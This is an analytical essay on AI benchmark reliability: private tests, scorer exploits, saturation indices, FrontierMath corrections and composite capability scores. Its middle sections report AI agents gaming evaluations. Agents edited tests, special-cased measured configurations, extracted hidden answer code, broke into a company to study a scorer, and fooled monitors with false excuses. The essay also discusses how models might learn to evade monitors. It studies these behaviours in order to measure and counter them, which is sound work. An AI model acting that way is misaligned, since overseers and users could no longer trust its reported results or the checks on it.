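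Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. Three developers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 flawed tasks remained. Because the tests were public, any researcher could have found the unmentioned function name in the Pylint task. Only the owner of a private benchmark could find such a fault, and the owner has little reason to publicise it. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks such as those in GDPval, which trained reviewers grade by hand. These tasks are harder to memorise. But when a company competes on tasks it commissioned, outside reviewers need access to a random sample of the tasks and graded answers, and the company should publish the tasks when it retires them.

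## When the system being tested exploits the scorer

Keeping test questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, but an agent may still pass a private test without doing the task, because an automatic scorer checks only a sign of success. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with a list of expected outputs, so a program that only returns the listed outputs will pass. An agent with enough access to the computer can alter the clock that a timer relies on. A language model acting as judge may accept a false but plausible explanation.

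Such exploits are older than language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which a program evolved ways to land a simulated aircraft. One solution applied a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

Fresh questions don't necessarily expose the problem, because a flaw in the scoring rule raises scores on old and new tasks alike.

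Stronger agents find more of these flaws because they are better at reading the code around a task and get more tools and time. As with pass@k, repeated tries add up, so a 3% chance of finding an exploit in each round of work becomes 78% over fifty rounds. Training probably contributes too. Developers reward models for results that a program can verify, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* notes that this can encourage shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. METR reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that July, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

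### A search that keeps whatever runs faster

An agent doesn't have to tamper with anything to exploit a scorer. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up programs for a graphics processor. There were 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each run worked as follows:

1. The model received a specification, a working program and the results of earlier attempts, and wrote a new version.
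2. A testing program checked the new version's output and timed it on a few measured configurations, usually three, such as different problem sizes.
3. If the new version scored higher than the best so far, it took its place. Otherwise, the loop kept the old one.
4. After 10 to 15 rounds, the testing program ran the final version on a held-out configuration, whose results had played no part in the search.

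With three measured configurations, the score was

S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

where f is the program's speed as a share of the fastest the hardware allows. Any wrong output reduced S to zero. The prompts did not ask the models to game the test, and the specifications required programs that worked for any configuration.

In 53 of the 65 completed runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration, where the program was less than 5% faster or gave wrong output. On one cryptographic task, Opus wrote a special path for a setting that all the measured configurations shared, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. Compared with the starting program, the final one ran 8.1 times as fast on those configurations but 10% slower on the held-out one.

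The table gives the number of programs of each kind. The total excludes the last row because those programs passed the held-out check.

| What happened on the held-out configuration | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but slow, because the model had tuned only for the measured configurations | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong output from code that the search had never run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
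| Little or no gain, because the method suited only the measured data or sizes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No gain, because the hardware was already at its limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total that did not carry over | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Passed with code written for a held-out configuration that the specification had disclosed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 30% therefore covers more than gaming, although Gallego at one point describes it as the rate of gaming. Two of the 16 programs were real improvements with no room to show a gain. Three used a method that didn't generalise, which also happens in honest work. The other 11, or 21% of the 53, had code that was tuned for the measured configurations or wrong outside them. One of these 11 failed because of a mistaken constant, which may have been an ordinary bug that no test had caught. Adding the four programs in the last row brings the share to 28%.

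The counts can't rank the models either, because nearly every figure comes from a single run per model and task on one type of chip. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the categories, and a second automated grader agreed with it in 15 of 21 cases. Repeated runs give some support to the main finding. When Gallego reran the task with the "benchmark case", Opus wrote different specialised code, and the held-out speed was again 0.89 times that of the starting program.

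Whether specialised code is a fault depends on what the score is for. The code would suit a company that only runs the measured sizes, but the 8.1-fold speedup would mislead anyone who takes it as a sign of general skill at writing fast programs.

### Which countermeasures worked in the search

Gallego tested one countermeasure directly. Three specifications had accidentally given away the held-out configuration, either by naming it or by listing it among a few options. New runs with all three models compared the original wording with a version that left this information out. With the original wording, four of nine programs contained code written for the held-out configuration, and all four cases disappeared with the new wording. (GPT-5.5 once covered a held-out setting without being told, probably because it is a published standard, but that program handled every setting well.)

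The disclosure had a small effect on the pass rate. Seven of nine programs passed the held-out check with it and eight of nine without it. On one task, GPT-5.5's program with the disclosure was 2.31 times as fast as the starting program, compared with 0.68 times as fast without it. Chance may explain part of that difference, because Opus failed the same task with the disclosure and passed without it.

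The other lessons come from reading the code rather than from experiments. Instructions did little to prevent exploits. The specification for one task prohibited writing a setting into the program as a constant, so the model's program read the setting as required and then switched to a special path for it. An automatic scan for such switches would catch many cases but not all. For example, Opus doubled the speed of one program without adding a special path, by rewriting a routine that the measured configurations used three times per thread. The held-out configuration used the routine fifteen times, which exhausted the chip's fastest memory and cut the speed to a third of the starting program's.

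A held-out check must also measure what the score measures. Eight of the nine programs in the table's first row gave correct output on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the starting program, so a check of correctness alone would have passed them. The held-out configuration also has to be hard to guess. GPT-5.5 wrote fast paths for power-of-two grid sizes, and the check caught them because it used sizes of 192 and 1,536.

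Gallego also calculates how far a measured score could exceed the true average over all configurations:

r = B × √([(k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / (2N))

B is the range of possible scores, N is the number of measured configurations, k is the amount of feedback in bits, and β is the accepted risk that the true error exceeds r. Ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback give k = 10. With three configurations and a risk of 5%, r is 1.33 × B, which is larger than the whole range of scores, so the formula guarantees nothing about the score's accuracy. To guarantee an error below a tenth of that range, a tester would need about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 with feedback as detailed as the models actually received. The formula assumes randomly drawn configurations and covers the worst strategy, so it doesn't predict the usual error. In the experiment, 70% of the gains carried over.

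### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

On an ordinary benchmark, a model may pass a test through honest work or through an exploit. Zhong and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took 349 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In one version, a single test requires a wrong result, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. For the software repairs, the researchers checked that neither the original human fix nor the unchanged code passed the altered tests.

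The agent could see and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. It was told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. It could pass only by breaking these instructions, so any pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test. On the repairs with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%.

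Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and code that returned different outputs for the same input on successive calls. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Small changes to the protocol had large effects. The table gives GPT-5's cheating rates with contradictory tests.

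| Change in the protocol | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | Software repairs | 54% | 9% |

The stricter wording made no significant difference to scores on the original LiveCodeBench problems. The option to stop also cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, because agents use tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved the scores and blocked the Claude models' main method of cheating, but not other methods.

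Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate on the ordinary software repairs from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. A scaffold with more tools also raised both rates. Testers who allow more attempts in order to draw out an agent's full ability should therefore expect more exploits too.

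These percentages don't show how much cheating raises an ordinary score, because an agent that cheats on half of all impossible tasks may still solve possible ones honestly. A low rate may mean that a model is honest or that it is too weak to find an exploit. Cheating was more common on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, which suggests that an agent often needs to understand the code before it can get around the tests.

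CheatBench, a newer test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts on a wider range of work. IT Brew reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek models and 78% for Grok. One of the CheatBench researchers had earlier seen agents use image generators to fake 3D renderings in freelance design work. The rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench because the tasks and definitions differ. But given both sets of results, it isn't safe to assume that exploits affect all models equally and leave rankings intact.

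### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, exploits made one of the most widely cited capability measurements almost unusable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The problem persisted even though METR had revised the suite in January, in part to fix or remove tasks that were easy to exploit.

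The estimate depends on how the tester scores the runs in which METR detected cheating:

| Scoring rule for cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At a recent pace of one doubling every four months, the choice of rule can change the estimate by about a year and a half of progress.

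An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating changes the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. If METR's logistic curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, these rates correspond to horizons of 6, 16 and 43 hours.

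Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model's ability, since an agent can take a shortcut on a task it could have completed honestly. The rule makes more sense as a measure of usefulness, because an exploit is no use to someone who asked for working software. Any cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success, so 11.3 hours isn't a strict lower bound.

Discarding the runs avoids that judgement but assumes the remaining ones are representative. If the model cheats mostly where it would otherwise fail, the remaining runs make it look better than it is. For Sol, discarding runs left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

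If cheating counts as success, the result fairly measures how often the model passes the scorer by any means. But the time scale then loses its meaning, because a task might take a person 20 hours to do properly and far less to cheat on, and the model would still get credit for 20 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Scoring a handful of long tasks differently can therefore change the estimate. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

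METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. This may well be right, but the independent measurement had failed, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

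METR published newer evaluations in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should make estimates near the top of the range more stable. People mark some tasks in place of an automatic scorer, which is slower and more subjective. Neither change settles how to score a run in which the model cheated.

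### Detecting exploits and reporting them

Held-out checks catch exploits that work only on the measured cases, as in the graphics programs. They don't help if the same flawed clock or judge scores the held-out cases, so someone also has to examine how the agent got its result.

Reading every record of a long run is slow, and automatic monitors miss a lot. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models records of known cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench, but on the software repairs Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and the stronger Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the monitor accepted the agent's claim that its code was for "backward compatibility". If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating, and the monitor catches 60% of the cheating, the corrected score is 58%, which is 8 points too high. METR uses language models, keyword searches and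 manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review each flagged run.

Monitoring can also lose its value if developers train models, even by accident, to avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. METR warns that if later models appear to cheat much less, they may have learned to evade the monitors. A fall in detected cheating is therefore reassuring only if the tester has reason to think detection still works.

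Developers who choose among many answers by score can also let lower-scoring answers win sometimes. Khalaf and colleagues analyse a method that picks one of n answers at random, with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, the score has no influence, and when λ is very large, the highest-scoring answer almost always wins. A moderate λ reduces the chance of picking an answer only because the scorer overrates it, but also gives up some real improvement.

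Reporting the score under several rules requires no new runs. If the results are close together, readers can ignore the issue, but if they are as far apart as Sol's, readers know that the headline figure depends mainly on the choice of rule. The published range should come with the detected cheating rate and a description of how reviewers looked for cheating.

Exploits are arguably more than failures, because finding a weakness in an unfamiliar test environment takes skill in reading code. An evaluator concerned about hacking or about agents escaping their restrictions should record this as a capability, but it is a different capability from the one the test is meant to measure. A model that gets around the tests for a software repair has not shown whether it can repair the software.

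Counting an exploit as a failure can therefore make a score too low, just as a bad prompt can, because the model may have an ability that the test didn't reveal. A safety evaluator who records a failure may then underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. The most informative response is to close the loophole, tell the agent clearly what the task rules out and run it again. If the agent then succeeds honestly, it has shown the skill being tested, while an honest failure is evidence that it lacks the skill. Repeat runs are expensive on tasks that take a person days, however, and a capable agent may find another loophole.

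## Why benchmarks stop separating the best models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all get nearly the same score. It is then much less useful, even if its questions are fresh and nobody can fool its scorer. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to better models and to test questions that have probably ended up in training data. Faults in the test or a shortage of hard tasks can also keep the top scores close together.

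### A formula for saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the benchmark allows. The definition doesn't require models to match human performance, because they can pass that level and still differ from each other. If the top models are indistinguishable but score far below the maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

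Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in the scores:

noise = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, and n is the number of questions. The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues describe a value of at least 0.7 as "high" and at least 0.9 as "very high".

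GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions. In the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, the top five models score 96.0%, 95.3%, 94.6%, 93.7% and 93.7%. The gap between first and fifth is 2.3 points and the noise is 8.3 points, so R is 0.28 and the index is 0.93.

The ordinary standard error of that gap would be only 2.2 points. The index uses a larger figure because it divides by √n instead of n, which in effect treats the 198 questions as 14. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would give the largest ones almost no noise. The lead on GPQA Diamond could easily be chance under either formula. But suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on a test of 1,000 questions. The gap is three ordinary standard errors, which is clear evidence of a real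 difference, yet the index is 0.75, or "high".

The index also leaves out half of the definition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models that all score 3% on a very hard test would get a high value too.

### What predicted saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 evaluation documents that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, then added widely cited ones and some that filled gaps in the sample. The final sample had 60 benchmarks, all text-only. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

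That share of nearly half depends on the noise formula. Using n instead of √n lowers every index, so fewer benchmarks would count as saturated. Only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same one of the survey's five categories, but their order changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The survey is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

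| Feature | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated up to two years after release, 54.5% after more than five | The trend alone is not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger tests are less saturated | The index falls automatically as n grows |
| Private answers | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 are private |
| Expert authorship | Less saturation at similar ages | Expert-written tests also tend to be newer |
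| Open-ended answers | No clear difference | None as to age, which is similar in both groups |
| Several languages | Less saturation | These tests are 16 months younger on average |

In a regression that considered the features together, a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. However, the index itself depends partly on the number of questions. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.91 with 100 questions and 0.41 with 10,000. Larger tests do separate models better, but the regression doesn't independently confirm this.

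The finding on private answers is weaker than the abstract suggests, because four private benchmarks are too few to detect even a large benefit. Suppose that half of all benchmarks with public answers become saturated, but only a quarter of those with private answers do. At least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time, so privacy would seem to make no difference.

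Having experts write benchmarks looks more promising, but one of the survey's examples is already out of date. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, among the expert-written benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated for years. The five models in OpenAI's table now score between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

### The ceiling set by wrong answers

Mistakes in an answer key lower the highest score a model can honestly earn, and they can also put models in the wrong order. On a 1,000-question multiple-choice test with 60 wrong keys, a perfect solver loses 60 marks and scores 94%. A weaker model that solves 95% of questions but has memorised the 60 wrong keys gets 893 marks on the 940 correctly keyed questions and 60 on the rest, so it scores 95.3% and ranks above the perfect solver.

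On such a test, a score well above 94% is a reason to suspect contamination. A model could also reach that score without contamination if it shares the question writers' misconceptions, or if it happens to choose the answer in the key when two are defensible. These coincidences are much less likely when the answer is a long number or an algebraic expression.

In practice, nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, for example, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025, Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* allowed for 10%. In May 2026, after an AI-assisted review, a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version released that June, Epoch fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all.

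Those faults had made models look worse than they were. By October 2025, 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of FrontierMath, had not been solved by any model in any run Epoch had collected. Epoch thought about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. It later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. If those were largely the unsolved ones, much of the apparent limit on the models came from faults in the test.

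Checking every question by hand is expensive, so researchers look for patterns in models' answers that point to bad questions. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask each of six models every question 20 times and rank the models by overall performance. They flag a question if weaker models do better on it than stronger ones by more than chance would explain. A wrong answer key can produce this pattern because a stronger model is more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

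The method flagged 27% to 32% of the questions on MMLU and 48% to 58% on GPQA, depending on the models used. Hu and colleagues treat the flags only as a guide to which questions people should check. Wrong answer keys can hardly explain most of the GPQA flags, at least in the Diamond subset, where leading models score well above 90%. A tempting wrong answer can also mislead a medium-sized model more often than a small one that guesses. On GSM8K, the share of questions flagged rose from 4% to 28% with a different set of models, so the flags depend on the models as well as the questions.

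### FrontierMath Tier 4

The fastest well-documented rise in scores to a ceiling was on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch added to the benchmark in July 2025. Each answer is a mathematical object that a program can check, so guessing is almost useless.

| Model | When | Version of the test | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2025 | Original | 3 of 48 | 6.3% |
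| GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | Original | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Original | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | Original | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

The first score comes from AI World, the last from OpenAI, and the others from Epoch. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting. Some of the counts are calculated from the percentages, and all of them exclude the two problems that Epoch has made public.

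The largest jump in the table coincides with the correction. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 48. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, the same answers would now score 18 out of 41, or 44%. If it had also solved the 12 corrected problems but been marked wrong because of faults in the test, it would now score 30 out of 41, or 73%. The correction alone could therefore have raised its score by up to 35 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

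The corrections can explain only part of the rise. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that models had together solved 20 of the 48 problems across all runs up to GPT-5.4 Pro's. Adding all 12 corrected problems brings the total to 32 at most, but Astra solved 40. At least eight of the problems it solved had therefore needed no correction and had not been solved by any earlier model.

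Better elicitation also contributed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it. In an earlier trial on Tiers 1–3, the higher limit raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical problems with the usual scaffold, so its 31% and the previous record of 19% come from different protocols. Web search may also matter. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch's collection with a search tool, solved 14 problems on Tiers 1–3 that no other system had solved.

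Targeted training is harder to assess. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If it had trained on them, its models should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them, solving 18% compared with 50% of the held-back problems. Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in this result. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, a difference that Epoch does not consider statistically significant. But the held-back problems may be easier, which could hide a benefit from access. Testing a rival company's model on both groups would show whether they are equally hard.

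Claude Fable 5's score of 88% is better evidence because Anthropic had no access to the private problems, so a model can evidently do very well without them. The model may still have practiced heavily on similar mathematics, but practice that helps with unseen research problems has probably increased its ability.

Models reached some correct answers by routes that the problem writers hadn't intended. On one problem, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Finding such a paper is useful in research, but it isn't the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, noted that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts. But when the geometer Joel Hass proposed a harder version of a problem that GPT-5.2 Pro had just solved, the model solved that one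 too.

The evidence therefore supports a large gain in ability, but not one of 91 points. Running the 2025 models on the corrected problems with the 2026 protocol would measure the gain most directly.

OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated, but Akhtar and colleagues' index gives it only 0.18, which they would call low saturation. The five models in OpenAI's table score between 73.2% (Claude Opus 5) and 97.6%. Both descriptions make sense because Tier 4 can still distinguish Astra from Opus 5 but could not distinguish Astra from a better model.

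### ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam

Leading models solved only a few per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in spring 2025. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, scored 92.5%, Astra scored 95.0%, and three Claude models scored between 89% and 90%.

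No correction like FrontierMath's explains this rise, and models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the puzzles' solutions are private. Training on similar puzzles is a more serious possibility, because anyone can generate them in large numbers. Like general practice with multiple-choice questions, this training would not inflate the score, but the score might then be weak evidence of how well a model learns unfamiliar rules in general, which the test is supposed to measure.

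Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3's games in the Standard harness. This could mean that its skill is limited to grid puzzles, but the harness may also have lowered its score, as it did Astra's. A cleaner test would give models equal practice on grid puzzles, then compare them on puzzles with a different kind of rule. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores comes from general ability and how much from practice.

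Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions from many fields, have risen more slowly. The best were below 10% when the exam appeared in early 2025. In OpenAI's table of results with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 65.0%, followed by two other Claude models at about 64% and Astra at 57.2%. Astra beats all three Claude models on every other academic test in the table, so the exam still provides information that the other tests don't.

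The slower rise has several possible causes. Many of the questions depend on obscure facts, which better reasoning can't supply. Errors in the answer key may also put the highest achievable score well below 100%, so 65% may be closer to the top than it looks. Elicitation matters too. The UK AI Security Institute's study of inference compute found that a larger token budget added 8 points even without feedback. Scores with tools are also hard to compare across companies, because one company's search tool may find more than another's, including answers posted online. It isn't possible to separate these effects using the published scores alone, and a careful audit of the answer key would be the obvious first step.

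### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Time horizons have no maximum score, but measuring them requires tasks that are long enough. In spring 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", because just five of METR's test tasks take a person that long.

With so few tasks, one result can change the estimate severalfold. Suppose the estimate depended only on five 16-hour tasks, and the log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, which is a typical rate. A model that solved three of the five would have a horizon of about 26 hours, and one that solved four would have a horizon of 79 hours. If a model solved all five, there would be no finite best estimate, because a longer horizon would always fit the results slightly better. METR's real estimate also uses the shorter tasks, which makes it a little more stable.

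Readers can tell that a test is near its limit when scores approach 100%, but METR's measure is in hours, and a result of "16 hours" doesn't show how close the test is to its limit. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* already describes the measure as saturated.

### What can replace a saturated test

The simplest replacement is a harder test of the same kind, but it may not last: Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* notes that new benchmarks are less and less likely to last more than a year. Harder tests can also be very small. First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had only ten in its second round, and the best model got six or seven basically right, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Each problem is worth 10 percentage points, and the standard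 error at that score is about 15, so the test can't separate models that are close together.

Recent test material can make an old benchmark format useful again. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% against Sol's 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that some of these vulnerabilities were in the models' training data, so it built a version from vulnerabilities reported between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol scored 5.5%. The gap between the models widened from 21.5 to 33.5 points, and Astra's score now has room to rise. The new cases may also be harder, so Astra's 61-point drop can't be treated as a measure of contamination, and outsiders can't check because the test is internal to OpenAI.

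Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual recipe for reasoning tests no longer works. The recipe is a text-only, easily graded task that takes experts a few hours at most and that they do better than AI. Epoch advises giving up at least one of these features.

Benchmark designers can easily make a test that is hard for the best models if they don't limit it to text. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, although people seem to manage the task in well under half an hour. But such a test doesn't measure whether a model can handle a long legal document.

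Benchmarks can include more realistic work, such as writing an article or analysing data, if the answers don't have to be easy to grade. The official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same rules they applied to contestants, but few other fields have judges with decades of practice at agreeing on marks. In most other fields, human grading is slow and the graders' tastes affect the score, as they do on Arena.

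Tests can also go beyond what people can do. Some ask a model to make a program as fast as possible, so there is no maximum score. However, these tests need an automatic timer or scorer, which an agent working for a higher score can exploit, as the experiment with graphics programs showed.

Unsolved problems are another way to test models beyond human ability. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page describes FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch announced in September 2026. It consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and nobody had solved by that August, so there is no answer key to leak. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose them for their significance. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

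Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that the choice of problems is subjective. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this quality by August 2026, so early scores may be close to zero, and a test on which every model scores zero separates them no better than one on which every model scores 100%. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a problem may be slightly too hard for a model or far beyond anyone. Once a proof is published, it becomes training material for later models, so each problem can be properly solved only once. Translating a problem into Lean can also introduce a mistake that makes it easy, so a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

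A tester can instead keep the saturated benchmark and compare the costs of models that score the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. For a company that already finds both models good enough, the lower cost is more useful than another point of accuracy.

But cost depends on the prices developers set. Astra's price per token is 2.5 times Sol's, and if OpenAI halved it, Astra would look twice as efficient without any change to the model. Counting tokens avoids that problem, although a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Neither measure helps a safety evaluator, who needs to know the hardest tasks a model can do at any price an attacker could pay.

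## What a single capability number can and cannot tell

Even if every benchmark worked perfectly, it would still be unclear whether one number can summarize all the results. The main argument for using one number is that models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. But this pattern may have causes other than a single ability, and a buyer or safety evaluator may need information that the number leaves out.

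### Scores that rise and fall together

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The subject of the tests made little difference. Epoch's summary gives medians of 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. (Its notes on method give the two figures the other way round.)

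The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in human test scores in 1904 and attributed it to general intelligence. Researchers still study such patterns with principal component analysis and factor analysis.

Suppose many models take two coding tests and two mathematics tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.9 and tests of different subjects at 0.6. The tester rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

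| Component | What it combines | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All four scores, equally weighted | 3.1 | 77.5% |
| Second | Coding scores minus mathematics scores | 0.7 | 17.5% |
| Third and fourth | The difference between two tests of one subject | 0.1 each | 2.5% each |

The first variance is the sum of one test's correlations with all four tests, including itself: 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.1.

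Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. With one factor, the formula is

score on test b = λ_b × g + u_b

where g is the model's level on the common factor, λ_b is the test's loading (how strongly its scores depend on g), and u_b is everything peculiar to that test, including noise. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. One factor can't reproduce the example exactly, because loadings high enough to give 0.9 within each subject would also give 0.9 between subjects.

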